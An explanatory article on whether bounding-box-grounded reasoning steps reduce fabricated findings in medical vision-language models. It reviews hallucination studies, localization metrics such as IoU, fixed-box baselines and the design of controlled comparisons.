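# Whether bounding-box-grounded reasoning steps reduce hallucination in medical vision-language models, and how such claims are tested

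## Fabricated findings in medical image question answering, and what a grounded reasoning step is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. One of its standard tasks in medicine is medical visual question answering (medical VQA), in which the model answers a question about an X-ray, a scan or a microscope slide. The question can be closed, with a fixed set of answers such as yes and no, or open, with no fixed set. Patients and trainee radiologists now upload scans to chatbots built on such models.

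Medical vision-language models sometimes report findings that the image does not support, such as a fracture in an intact spine. These fabricated findings are one kind of hallucination. To reduce them, some developers have proposed grounded reasoning steps, each tied to a bounding box, which is a rectangle marked on the image. They argue that a step tied to a location is harder to invent. How much this could help depends on why models fabricate findings.

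### From image and question to text

*Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* (Hartsock and Rasool, 2024) describes how these models usually answer a question about an image. The model first converts the question and the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. A common type of image encoder, the vision transformer, cuts the image into small patches, converts each patch into a vector, and adds information about the patch's position. Some models combine the two sets of vectors immediately, while others process them separately and merge them later. A decoder then writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written.

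Fabricated findings can arise in that last step. The decoder computes which word is likely to come next, and a word can be likely because of the patches or because of the surrounding text. Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, so many radiology reports mention the two together. A model that has just written about the fluid is therefore more likely to write about an enlarged heart, even if the heart in the image is a normal size. The wording of the question can have the same effect, as when "What type of fracture is visible?" implies that there is a fracture.

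Models can answer many questions about medical images from text alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent leading models of late 2025 questions about images without attaching any image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked to name the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with textbook detail. The group also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading VLM in the comparison, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Asadi and colleagues suspect this happens because training rewards the correct next word however the model reaches it, and relying on language is often the shortest route. They did not examine the models' internals, so this remains a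 hypothesis.

Familiar patterns seem to pull on models even when the image is there. One question in the 2025 Japanese radiology board examination showed a lung scintigraphy, which maps blood flow and air flow in the lungs with a radioactive tracer. The classic abnormal pattern is a mismatch, with poor blood flow and normal air flow, and it suggests a clot. In this patient both were poor. All four models that Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, tested described the air flow as normal and concluded that there was a mismatch. (Four of five newly certified radiologists got the question wrong as well, so this weakness is not peculiar to machines.)

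### How often it happens

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation from the university hospital in Aachen, measured how often seven VLMs hallucinated on 180 images (60 radiographs, 60 CT images and 60 MRI images). Two radiologists had chosen a single image for each patient that clearly showed the disease, so the task was easier than reading a whole scan. Each model read every image twice, once with only a request for the most likely diagnosis and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint added, for a total of 2,520 readings. Two board-certified radiologists counted a reading as hallucinated if it contained at least one finding that was absent from the image, or if it misidentified the type of scan or the part of the body.

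By that definition, 1,875 readings (74.4%) contained a hallucination. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate (51.7%) and Perplexity AI the highest (82.8%). LLaVA-Med, a model built for biomedical images, hallucinated no less often (73.6%) than the general-purpose ChatGPT-4o (72.8%). Nearly all of the hallucinations were fabrications, since only 117 readings mistook the scan type or body part. The models named the correct diagnosis in 17.3% of readings.

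The fabrications were also hard to spot from the text. The radiologists separately judged whether the findings a model described fit its own diagnosis, regardless of whether those findings were present in the image. ChatGPT-4o's findings fit its diagnosis in 169 of 180 cases.

Adding the patient's details raised accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0% and lowered the share of hallucinated readings from 81.4% to 67.4%. (The paper's text gives 83.5% for the image-only readings, but its count of 1,026 out of 1,260 works out to 81.4%.) This doesn't show that the models made better use of the image, because they frequently cited the symptoms as their reason and no feature of the image. A model that guesses the right disease from the symptoms will then describe that disease's typical findings, and some of those will be present in the image. Miki and colleagues likewise warn that descriptions generated from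 textual cues can be correct by chance. Fabricated findings can therefore become rarer even if the model uses the image no more than before, and anyone who credits bounding boxes with such a drop has to rule this out.

The Aachen group ran its models between December 2024 and March 2025, and newer models diagnose much better. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) measured 30% accuracy for GPT-5 in August 2025, against 83% for radiologists, on 50 deliberately hard cases. By November of that year, Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% on the same cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. A second version of the test has 200 cases and subtracts points for confident errors. The best of 16 models on that version, Claude Fable 5, scored 758 out of a possible 2,000 points, compared with 988.7 for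 radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 74.4% figure, which comes from early-2025 models, to current ones.

Better diagnosis has not eliminated the problem, though. Two radiologists in the Japanese study sorted the 109 worst-rated image descriptions by type of error, and invented lesions were the most common, with 47. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists assigned a main cause to each of 100 wrong answers about neurological cases and attributed only 13 to fabricated findings. These figures are compatible because the studies counted different things. The Aachen radiologists counted every reading with any fabrication in it, the Japanese pair looked only at poor descriptions, and the neurologists looked only at wrong answers and allowed one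 main cause for each.

### Boxes, regions and steps

A region of interest is the part of the image that an expert has marked as holding the evidence for the answer. A bounding box is a rectangle on the image, defined by the coordinates of two opposite corners. In an image 1,000 pixels wide and high, the box (700, 700, 880, 880) has its top-left corner 700 pixels from both the left and top edges, and its bottom-right corner 880 pixels from both.

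Chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Direct answering means answering without it. A grounded reasoning step is a step in a chain of thought that cites a region of the image as evidence, here marked by a bounding box.

The idea came from work on everyday photographs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, who built the photograph dataset MM-GCoT, worried about models that give the right answer while attending to an irrelevant part of the picture. Their formula for grounded reasoning, with the symbols slightly changed, is

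$$P(A \mid I, Q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(R_t, G_t \mid I, Q, R_{<t}, G_{<t})$$

*I* is the image, *Q* the question, and *A* the answer, which comes at the end of a chain of *n* steps. *R<sub>t</sub>* is the text of step *t*, and *G<sub>t</sub>* is its bounding box. Each step depends on the image, the question, and all earlier text and boxes. Strictly, the product is the probability of the whole chain, not of the answer alone.

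Grounded reasoning is meant to make a model's next words depend on what is inside the box it has just drawn, such as one around the base of the left lung. The formula allows this dependence but does not require it. A box is often just a string of digits that the decoder writes in the same way as it writes words. Unless the system crops the region and feeds it back in, the model has no more image information after writing the box than it had before.

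### One question, three answers

Suppose a frontal chest X-ray, 1,000 pixels square, shows a small pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) on the patient's left. The fluid has blunted the left costophrenic angle, the normally sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The heart is normal in size. Chest X-rays show the patient as if facing the viewer, so the patient's left is on the right of the image. An expert has marked the region of interest at (700, 700, 880, 880). The question is whether there is an effusion and, if so, on which side. The case and the answers are invented.

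| Way of answering | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | Yes, on the left. |
| Text-only reasoning | An effusion blunts the costophrenic angle. The left angle is blunted. The heart is enlarged, which suggests heart failure. Yes, on the left. |
| A box on each step | The right costophrenic angle (120, 700, 300, 880) is sharp. The left costophrenic angle (700, 700, 880, 880) is blunted. Yes, on the left. |

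All three answers are correct, so a test that scores only the answer would rate them the same. But the text-only reasoning contains a fabricated finding, the enlarged heart. Direct answering gives no reasoning to check, so a reader can't tell whether the model used the image or guessed. The boxed version gives the reader two places in the image to check.

It can still go wrong, and in more than one way.

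A reasoning step can name a real finding but put it in the wrong place. The model correctly writes that the left angle is blunted but puts the box at (120, 700, 300, 880), over the patient's right side. Real models also misplace findings in their written answers. In the Japanese study, GPT-5.1 placed a left ovarian mass on the right and still chose the correct diagnosis. Datta and colleagues describe a patient with a parasitic cyst in the heart's right atrium. GPT-5 recognized a cystic lesion in the middle of the chest but did not place it in the heart.

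A model can box the right place and still fabricate the finding, for example by drawing a perfect box around a normal-sized heart and writing that the heart is enlarged. GPT-5 did something close to this in another of Datta and colleagues' cases, when it reported multiple cysts in both kidneys of a patient whose kidneys looked normal and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. Boxes around those kidneys could still have been accurate. In written descriptions, this mistake tends to be hard to separate from the previous one. The Japanese radiologists used a single category, "misdescription", for lesions with either the location or the characteristics wrong, and put 37 of the 109 poor descriptions in it.

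A model can describe an image correctly and still give an answer that contradicts its description. For example, it might box the left costophrenic angle, correctly call it blunted, and then answer that there is no effusion. GPT-5 noted a slender heart and diaphragms pushed down by over-inflated lungs in an abnormal chest X-ray, then called the image normal. The neurologists in *Beyond Classification Accuracy* attributed 51 of the 100 wrong answers they reviewed to a broader version of this error, in which the model observed the features correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

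Comparing the model's box with the expert's detects only errors of location. To detect a wrong description, someone who can read the image has to check the text against what is inside the box. Comparing the reasoning with the answer can show that the model ignored a step. A model could therefore get much better at drawing boxes and still fabricate findings, such as an enlarged heart, just as often.

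### The question sets

Most of the medical questions below come from four public datasets. VQA-RAD consists of clinicians' questions about radiology images from MedPix, an open online collection. SLAKE also covers radiology, with questions in English and Chinese, and includes boxes and outlines for organs and lesions. PathVQA contains questions about pathology images, many of them microscope slides from textbooks. The images in PMC-VQA come from figures in published biomedical articles, and a language model wrote the questions from the captions.

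None of the four datasets tests vision alone. One widely used version of the VQA-RAD test set has 430 yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. Of those questions, 201 ask whether something is present. These are awkward for boxed reasoning when the correct answer is no, because there is no lesion to enclose and a box can only mark where one would have been. The datasets are also difficult. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) reports average accuracies of 60.9% on SLAKE and 39.5% on PathVQA for the models it compares, as graded by a somewhat strict language model. Only SLAKE comes with expert boxes. On the other three, researchers can test whether boxed reasoning changes the answers, but they need new annotations to test whether the boxes are in the right place.

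## Stating the claim and choosing what to compare

Boxes make findings harder to invent only if the model gets a series of steps right. In the chest X-ray example, it has to put its box on the blunted left costophrenic angle, describe what is inside the box, and give an answer that follows from the description. When there is nothing to find, it has to report no abnormality instead of boxing healthy tissue and calling it diseased.

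If *B* means that the box lands on the evidence, *D* that the description of its contents is correct, and *A* that the answer follows from the description, then the chance that everything holds is

$$P(B, D, A) = P(B)\,P(D \mid B)\,P(A \mid B, D)$$

If three independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. The answer can still be correct when a step fails. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models about objects in everyday photographs, some edited to remove an object, and separately asked for a box around each object. One model, InternVL3.5-8B, gave a correct answer but a wrong box in 35.5% of all cases.

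### Box, description and answer

The main objection is that a model can make up a box as easily as a sentence, since it generates both as text. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-VL-8B drew a box for a person who had been edited out of the photograph.

The best argument for boxes is that an invented box is easier to catch than an invented sentence. A computer can measure how much a box overlaps with an expert's, so developers can penalize bad boxes during training. Checking a sentence usually takes someone who can read the image. Another argument is based on how people search images. *MedGround-R1* (2025), which trains a model to locate findings, has the model write coordinates after every region it mentions, on the grounds that reasoning about location involves moving attention from one region to another.

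If the training examples always describe what is inside the box, the model may learn to do the same, and a well-placed box could then improve the description. But the model may also learn to ignore the box's coordinates. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *S-Chain*, a study of brain MRI, that their model made only weak use of them.

A misplaced box early in the reasoning could also mislead the model, in the same way as a mistaken description. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, suggest that a medical model first describes what it sees and then reasons increasingly from that description instead of the image, so a mistake in the description carries through to the answer.

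A model can locate everything correctly and still fail at the last step, from description to answer. Ding and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of familiar things with an altered number of parts, such as a pig with an extra leg. The model drew the right number of boxes on 95 questions but answered only about seven of those correctly. For the pig, its boxes matched the edited legs, but it gave the same answer as for a normal pig. The model had drawn the boxes in a separate request and could not see them when it answered, so this result is weaker evidence against grounded reasoning than it looks. Putting the model's own boxes before the question fixed the failure when the boxes were right. That supports writing the box before the answer, at least for counting objects in pictures.

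### When there is nothing to box

Normal images are a hard case for boxed reasoning because a model that must attach a box to every step could give a fabricated finding a false location. Models already fabricate findings on such images. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on chest radiographs, including 153 with no abnormality among the labels extracted from their reports. On these normal images, Gemini 3 Flash fabricated a finding in 89.1% of its outputs and GPT-5.1 in 54.0%. The rates may be lower in ordinary use, since one of the three prompts invited speculation by asking for a list of possible diagnoses.

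Some localization models always return exactly one box, even when a sentence describes nothing to locate. In *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding*, Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson (2025) measured "negative accuracy", which is how often models correctly draw no box for a sentence such as "No pneumothorax" (no air between the lung and the chest wall). On PadChest-GR, a set of chest X-ray reports in which about 41% of test sentences need no box, the models that always draw one scored 0%, while MAIRA-2, which can draw none, scored 91.0%.

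Negative accuracy means little by itself. One of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained scored 99.8% while almost never drawing a box in the right place when there was something to find. The score also depends on the training data. Their source data attached six boxes to a sentence saying that there was no effusion, pneumothorax or edema, and a model trained on those data scored 0. After they removed the boxes from normal and negative sentences, and some redundant boxes elsewhere, the score rose to 86.5%.

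Zhang and colleagues use a box to mean "the finding is here". A box can also mean "the model looked here". In the earlier example, the model boxed the healthy right costophrenic angle and called it sharp, which is reasonable under the second meaning but an error under the first. Researchers have to choose one meaning before scoring and use the same one in training.

Leaving out the box is not the same as saying that a finding is absent. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, by Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), one model filled in a checklist of 12 findings, each with an optional box, and a second model used the checklist to judge a sentence from a report. The checklists often skipped findings, and when a sentence correctly said that a skipped finding was absent, one checking model accepted it 1.0%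 of the time and another 97.0%. A model should therefore write "no effusion" when it sees none, or its score will depend on how the checker treats findings that aren't mentioned.

### Three separate claims

Papers on grounded reasoning make three claims that need different evidence: that boxes make answers more accurate, that they reduce fabricated findings, and that they make the output easier to check. Le-Duc and colleagues do not separate these claims when they write that linking reasoning steps to image regions works by "reducing hallucinations and enabling transparent, trustworthy decision-making". Their main evaluation measured the accuracy of diagnoses and lesion grades, the overlap between boxes, and the similarity of the model's descriptions to the experts'. None of these measures counts fabricated findings. Text similarity is a poor substitute because "atrophy" and "no atrophy"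 differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

*CoTBox-TTT* (2025) similarly concludes from higher accuracy that one component of its method strengthens grounding. The method adjusts a model while it is being tested, and this component encourages two rounds of localization to agree. With that component alone, the LLaVA model's accuracy on closed VQA-RAD questions rose from 65.07% to 68.01%. But VQA-RAD has no expert boxes, so these scores can't show whether the boxes improved.

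Accuracy and fabrication can also respond differently to the same information. In *Synergistic Perception-Reasoning Governance*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave medical and general models the relevant regions either by writing the coordinates into the prompt or by weakening the signal from image patches outside the regions. Writing the coordinates gave the highest accuracy on closed questions in 9 of 12 model-dataset combinations, counting two ties, but weakening the other patches reduced fabricated findings in written reports most consistently. Someone choosing a method by its accuracy could easily pick the wrong one for reducing fabrications.

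Comparing answers with a reliable reference on the same questions is enough to support a claim of higher accuracy. A claim about fabricated findings requires checking each statement against the image or an expert's reading of it, for both normal and abnormal images. It also requires counting missed findings, because a model can fabricate less by reporting less. When Wang and Li combined the outputs of six models, fabrications fell by up to 84.8%, but the combination missed more real findings.

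Finding out whether boxed output is easier to check takes an experiment with human readers. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) offers a useful design, though it concerns boxes from detection software, not reasoning steps. Of its 180 chest radiographs, 120 showed a nodule or mass. Of these, 96 had a correct box, 12 had no box, and 12 had a box only in the wrong place. The other 60 radiographs showed no lesion, but 12 of them had a false box on something that readers often mistake for one, such as overlapping ribs. A test of grounded reasoning would also need correct boxes with false descriptions, and a group of readers who see the same text without boxes. It should measure how many of the model's errors the readers catch and how long it takes them.

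### Which versions of the model to compare

A fair test of what boxes add needs four versions of one model, all trained from the same starting point:

- **Direct answering:** the model learns to give only the answer.
- **Text-only reasoning:** it learns to write reasoning steps before the answer.
- **Shuffled boxes:** it learns the same steps, with boxes taken from other images.
- **True boxes:** it learns the same steps with the expert's boxes.

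Comparing direct answering with text-only reasoning shows the effect of the written reasoning, which can be harmful. Wu and colleagues found in 2026 that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average accuracy of all seven models they tested on medical questions. Without direct answering in the comparison, a study might credit the boxes with repairing a loss that the reasoning had caused.

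Comparing reasoning that uses shuffled boxes with text-only reasoning shows the effect of the format, meaning the extra digits and the practice in writing them, while comparing it with reasoning that uses true boxes shows the effect of location. Without the shuffled version, a gain from the format would look like a gain from correct box locations.

Models trained on incorrect reasoning steps or boxes can perform about as well as models trained on correct ones. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find paths through mazes by first writing out the steps of a search. Models trained on steps from a different maze did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with shuffled boxes answered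 closed SLAKE questions about as accurately as one trained with true boxes (79.7% against 78.4%). However, their boxes came from separate localization exercises, so the result may not apply when each reasoning step has its own box.

Comparing against only the shuffled version is also a mistake, because training on wrong boxes could make a model worse, and true boxes would then look helpful only by comparison. The invented accuracies below show how the same true-box result can support different conclusions.

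| Direct answering | Text-only reasoning | Shuffled boxes | True boxes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 75% | Correct location helps |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 75% | The format helps, but location adds nothing |
| 75% | 75% | 70% | 75% | Shuffled boxes do harm, and true boxes add nothing |
| 75% | 70% | 70% | 75% | True boxes only recover what reasoning lost |

Shuffling boxes between patients can leave them nearly correct, because chests look much alike and a box around one patient's heart will land close to the heart in another patient's image. Swapping boxes between different body regions is safer, as is reporting how much the shuffled boxes still overlap the correct ones. Each step should also keep its original number of boxes. If only positive findings have boxes, the presence of a box reveals the answer, and a shuffle that removes this clue changes more than location.

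A control that takes less compute is to give random boxes to a trained model. Hao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, and its scores fell on every benchmark they tried. This shows that the model used the coordinates in its prompt, but not that training it to write its own boxes would help.

All four versions should train on the same images, questions and answers, for the same number of steps. Otherwise a gain may come from extra training. For instance, Chen and colleagues' answer-only model trained on 7,765 examples, while the true-box model trained on those plus 1,391 more.

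Output length matters most when counting fabricated findings, because every extra sentence is another chance to make one up. Wang and Li found that outputs with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without, though part of this gap arose because yes-or-no questions produced both shorter answers and fewer errors. The three reasoning versions should therefore have the same number of steps and similar wording apart from the coordinates. Direct answering is a good baseline for accuracy but a poor one for fabrications, because an answer of a few words leaves little room for any.

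### Testing a difference on the same questions

Because every version answers the same questions, the results come in pairs. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the questions on which two versions differ. Suppose that the true-box and shuffled-box models each answer 400 questions, one per patient. These counts are invented:

| | Shuffled boxes correct | Shuffled boxes wrong |
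|---|---|---|
| **True boxes correct** | 262 | 30 |
| **True boxes wrong** | 18 | 90 |

The true-box model gets 292 questions right (73.0%) and the shuffled-box model 280 (70.0%). The 262 questions that both got right and the 90 that both got wrong say nothing about which is better. On the other 48, the true-box model wins 30 and loses 18. With *b* for the wins and *c* for the losses, the test statistic is

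$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-18)^2}{48} = 3.0$$

This is below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. If each of the 48 questions were equally likely to go either way, an exact calculation gives about an 11% chance of a split at least this uneven. The result doesn't show that location is useless either, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 6.4 percentage points, which includes gains large enough to be worthwhile.

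Now suppose the accuracies are the same but the models disagree on only 20 questions, with only the true-box model right on 16 and only the other model right on 4. The statistic rises to 7.2, and the exact probability falls to about 1.2%. If a paper reports only 73.0% and 70.0%, readers can't tell these two cases apart. The same test works for fabricated findings if each output is scored by whether it contains at least one.

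McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but they aren't when many questions concern the same image or patient. The S-Chain test set has 1,542 images from only nine patients, so treating them as independent pairs would greatly overstate the certainty of the result. To account for repeated images, *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (2026), which studies localization in photographs, repeatedly draws whole images at random and keeps all the questions about each one. The equivalent for medical data is to draw whole patients, but nine are too few to give a reliable confidence interval.

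The test also treats the two trained models as fixed, but retraining a model with a different random seed can change its score. Chen and colleagues' answer-only model went from 77.1% to 80.1% on closed SLAKE questions when retrained with a different seed. That change is as large as the three-point difference in the invented example, so each version needs several training runs before anyone can attribute such a difference to the boxes.

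## Checking that the boxes are in the right place

A box can support a reasoning step only if it covers the evidence. Researchers test this by comparing the model's box with one drawn by an expert. The same model can get very different scores depending on the size of the targets and on how the scoring program reads the coordinates. A localization score therefore means little without knowing how it was computed and what a trivial guess would have scored.

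### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For a predicted box *P* and an expert's box *E*,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap E)}{\text{area}(P \cup E)}$$

A perfect match scores 1, and boxes that don't touch score 0.

In the chest X-ray example, the expert's box around the left costophrenic angle measures 180 by 180 pixels, an area of 32,400. Suppose the model draws a box with the same center but sides twice as long, 360 by 360 pixels, an area of 129,600. The larger box contains the smaller one, so they share 32,400 pixels and together cover 129,600. The IoU is only 0.25, even though a reader using the model's box would still look at the correct corner of the lung.

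Suppose the target is a nodule 60 pixels across, and the model boxes the whole lung, 300 pixels wide and 600 high. The IoU is 3,600 / 180,000, or 0.02. The box contains the nodule but scores almost the same as a box in the wrong lung, which would get 0.

Some papers report the Dice coefficient instead, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For a single pair of boxes it follows directly from the IoU:

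$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{IoU}}{1 + \text{IoU}}$$

The two boxes above have Dice scores of 0.40 and 0.04. Dice is never lower than IoU, so a model can look better simply because its developers chose Dice.

Mean IoU is the average over all the questions. Accuracy at IoU 0.5 is the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. Both example boxes fail, since a box that encloses its target passes only if its area is at most double the target's, which means sides at most about 1.4 times as long. Both measures are useful because the same mean can come with very different accuracies. If ten boxes all have an IoU of 0.4, the mean is 0.4 and the accuracy is 0%. If four boxes are perfect and six miss completely, the mean is still 0.4 but the accuracy is 40%.

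Papers also differ in what they include in the average. *EyeVQA*, a September 2026 benchmark of eye images, scores a refusal as zero and includes it in the average. For images with several boxes, *RadSight*, a radiology model from July 2026, averages only the pairs of boxes that overlap by at least 0.3. If an image has three lesions and the model finds one with an IoU of 0.6 but misses the other two, the image contributes 0.6 under *RadSight*'s rule, whereas an average over all three lesions would be 0.2, although a table would label both "mean IoU".

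### What a fixed box would score

The simplest baseline is a box in the center of every image, regardless of its content. Chen and colleagues used this baseline when they tested localization on SLAKE. They wrote 418 queries, such as "Locate the liver", from the dataset's expert boxes, and ran the commercial models in May and July 2026.

| Model | When run | Mean IoU | Accuracy at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
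| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 0.24 | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | July 2026 | 0.20 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | July 2026 | 0.16 | 6.9% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | May 2026 | 0.13 | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2026 | 0.11 | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2026, local copy | 0.11 | 4.1% |
| *Fixed center box* | | *0.10* | *2.6%* |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 2026, local copy | 0.08 | 0.7% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 2026, local copy | 0.07 | 2.6% |
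| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 2026, local copy | 0.05 | 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf model meaningfully beats the center box, a baseline that ignores the image and boxes the middle. That seems too harsh on GPT-5.5, which more than doubled the baseline's mean IoU and reached almost seven times its accuracy, though it still fell short of an IoU of 0.5 on about four in five queries. The conclusion is fair for most of the other models, and the two medical models scored below the baseline.

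A center box is an easy baseline to beat. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (November 2026), a benchmark of biological images, instead used the average of the expert boxes as its fixed guess. That box had a mean IoU of 0.415, and 12 of the 18 models scored lower. A score of 0.40 would be below the baseline on that benchmark, while 0.24 on SLAKE is well above the baseline there.

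Medical images need a stricter test because organs sit in similar places from one patient to the next. The average liver box from the training images would probably overlap quite well with the liver in a new scan of the same kind, so a model that has learned only where livers usually are could score well without using anything specific to the patient. Scoring an average box for each organ and type of scan would show how much of a model's score comes from typical organ position.

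### Boxes that the program misreads

A model can put its box in the right place and still score zero if its coordinate format doesn't match the scoring program's. Models may give coordinates in pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, or on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and they may define a box by two opposite corners or by one corner plus a width and height. *MedVision*, a November 2025 benchmark, uses coordinates measured from the lower-left corner of the image, whereas most programs measure from the upper left. Under the *MedVision* rule, the correct box for the costophrenic angle is (0.70, 0.12, 0.88, 0.30). A program that measures from the top would place that box high in the image, where it doesn't overlap the expert's box.

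To avoid misreading boxes, the biology benchmark scores each model's output under eight box formats to find the one the model uses. Reading one model's boxes in the wrong format would have lowered its mean IoU by 0.68. Two other models, Molmo2-8B and Phi-3.5-Vision, mostly repeated the example box from the prompt, which was readable but unrelated to the image.

Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with their first program, which accepted coordinates only in square brackets and, in one experiment, rejected up to half of GPT-5.1's boxes. After they fixed it, the leading commercial models gave a readable box for 99–100% of the SLAKE queries, so the low scores in the table can't be due to unreadable output.

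A score of exactly zero can mean that a model's boxes were in the wrong format, because even badly placed boxes usually overlap a few targets by accident. *MedMO* (February 2026) reports an IoU of 38.5% and 40.5% for two versions of its medical model on DeepLesion, a collection of lesions on CT scans, while three other models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0.00%. The paper treats the zeros as a major weakness in localizing lesions, and the lesions may well have been too small for these models, but a format mismatch is worth ruling out first. Qwen3-VL-8B could draw boxes in the same evaluation, since it scored 16.4% on chest X-rays, slightly ahead of the newer MedMO version at 15.9%.

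The safest practice is to report both the share of boxes that are readable and a mean IoU that counts unreadable boxes as zero. A model that gives readable boxes for half of the queries, with a mean IoU of 0.4 on those, would then score 0.2 overall.

### Small targets and wrong sides

The same error in pixels lowers IoU far more on a small target. If the model's box for the 60-pixel nodule is the right size but 20 pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 0.5, compared with 0.875 for the same shift in a lung-sized box. Chen and colleagues split their 418 queries into four groups by target size and found that, as expected, most models had lower IoU on smaller targets.

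| Mean IoU by target size | Smallest quarter | Second | Third | Largest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 0.056 | 0.191 | 0.285 | 0.438 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (July 2026) | 0.102 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5.1 (July 2026) | 0.033 | 0.123 | 0.178 | 0.310 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (July 2026) | 0.016 | 0.106 | 0.119 | 0.212 |

GPT-5.5 scored almost eight times as high on the largest targets as on the smallest. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception, scoring highest on the middle two size groups. A common mistake was to box the whole organ when asked for a lesion inside it, as in the nodule example.

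Target size matters for grounded reasoning because the evidence for a diagnosis often takes up only a small part of the image. A test made up mainly of hearts and livers will overstate how well a model finds nodules and fractures. The same model can also get different average scores on two datasets because one has larger targets.

Left and right need a separate check. Chen and colleagues took 56 of the queries that named a side, such as "Left Kidney", and counted how often the center of the model's box fell in the opposite half of the image from the center of the expert's box. GPT-5.5 never swapped sides, but Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped them on 3 queries (5.4%), Qwen-VL-Max on 8 (14.3%), Gemini 3 Flash on 18 (32.1%), GLM-4V-Plus on 41 (73.2%) and GPT-5.1 on 42 (75.0%).

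The last two did worse than a coin toss, which would have swapped about 28. That suggests a consistent mistake rather than uncertainty. They may have taken "left" to mean the left of the picture instead of the patient's left. Mirroring their boxes and scoring them again would test this. Whatever the cause, a clinician who followed such a box would look at the wrong kidney. IoU alone doesn't distinguish this mistake from a harmless near miss, since both can score 0. Getting the side right also doesn't ensure an accurate box, since GPT-5.5 did so every time but had a mean IoU of only 0.24.

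### What training on boxes changes

Chen and colleagues then tested whether training could improve localization. They compared four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original model, one trained only on answers, one trained on the same answers plus localization exercises with shuffled boxes, and one trained on the same answers plus localization exercises with the expert's boxes. They tested all four on the same 418 queries.

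| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2026) | Readable boxes | Mean IoU | Accuracy at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | most queries | 0.11 | 4.1% |
| Answers only | 0 of 418 | none | 0.0% |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 418 of 418 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| Answers and true boxes | most queries | 0.39 | 40.2% |

After training on answers alone, the model lost the ability to give a box. When asked to locate something, it replied with phrases such as "Left Lung". A second training run with a different random seed had the same result. Accuracy on SLAKE rose, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the problem.

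Shuffled boxes restored only the format. The model drew a box every time, but its boxes were much less accurate than the fixed center box. Reporting only how often a model produces a valid box therefore would not show whether the boxes are in the right place.

True boxes did improve localization, and most of the gain remained on images that were not in the training set. Of the 168 images in the localization test, 81 (48.2%) had also appeared in training. On the rest, the model's mean IoU was 0.36 and its accuracy at IoU 0.5 was 36.4%, still better than any off-the-shelf model in the comparison. The smallest targets improved the most in relative terms, from 0.012 to 0.237 across all images.

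The true-box version also left out the box on 93% of questions that weren't about location, while the shuffled-box version drew one every time. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the model would do when asked to locate a finding that isn't there.

On closed SLAKE questions, the true-box version did about as well as the answer-only version, which could not draw boxes, so better boxes did not clearly improve the answers.

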